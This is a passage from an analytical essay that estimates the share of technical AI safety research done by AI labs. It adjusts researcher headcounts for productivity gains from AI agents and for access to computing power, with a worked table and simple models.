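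If a field lost a quarter of its 604 researchers but the rest became 2.2 times as productive, it would do about 65% more research than before, even though its headcount fell. Agents of this kind contributed little or nothing in 2022, so McAleese's headcount growth may understate the growth in research effort, though headcounts can't show by how much.

For the lab share, what matters is whether agents help lab researchers more than others. Let *m* be the amount of research that an average lab researcher does, divided by the amount that an average non-lab researcher does. The labs' share of research effort is then:

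*mL* / (*mL* + *N*)

With McAleese's 90 lab researchers and 514 others, the results are:

| Output of a lab researcher relative to a non-lab one (*m*) | Labs' share of research effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.4 | 20% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 64% |

If *m* was 1 in 2022, a rise to just over 1.41 would be enough for the labs' share of effort to have grown, even if McAleese's headcounts were exactly right. If *m* were 5.7, the labs would do half of all technical safety research with 15% of the researchers.

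People outside the labs can pay to use many of the same agents, so agents don't automatically favour the labs. But the labs can use models before release, and they own or control more computing power. Computing power matters more as agents do more of the research, because each additional agent needs processors. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates of how many copies of an AI engineer could run at once range from thousands to hundreds of millions. That range is so wide that counting agents as staff in an FTE total would make the human numbers almost irrelevant.

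Computing power also matters without agents, since training and testing large models requires a great deal of it. A simple model assumes that a researcher's output is proportional to *c*<sup>β</sup>, where *c* is their computing power and β measures how much it helps. At β = 0, extra computing power makes no difference, while at β = 1, doubling it doubles output. If lab researchers have ten times as much computing power as other researchers, a β of only 0.15 gives them the 41% advantage in output that would cancel the fall in lab share. A β of 0.5 would make each of them about three times as productive as other researchers.

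The exponent surely varies by subject. It is probably close to zero for mathematical theory and much higher for experiments that involve training large models many times. Adding up everyone's work with a single value of *m* would therefore exaggerate the labs' role in some kinds of safety research and understate it in others.

A lab's total computing power is also a poor guide to what its safety researchers can use, because they compete for it with teams that train and run commercial models. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the share of computing power it was promised.
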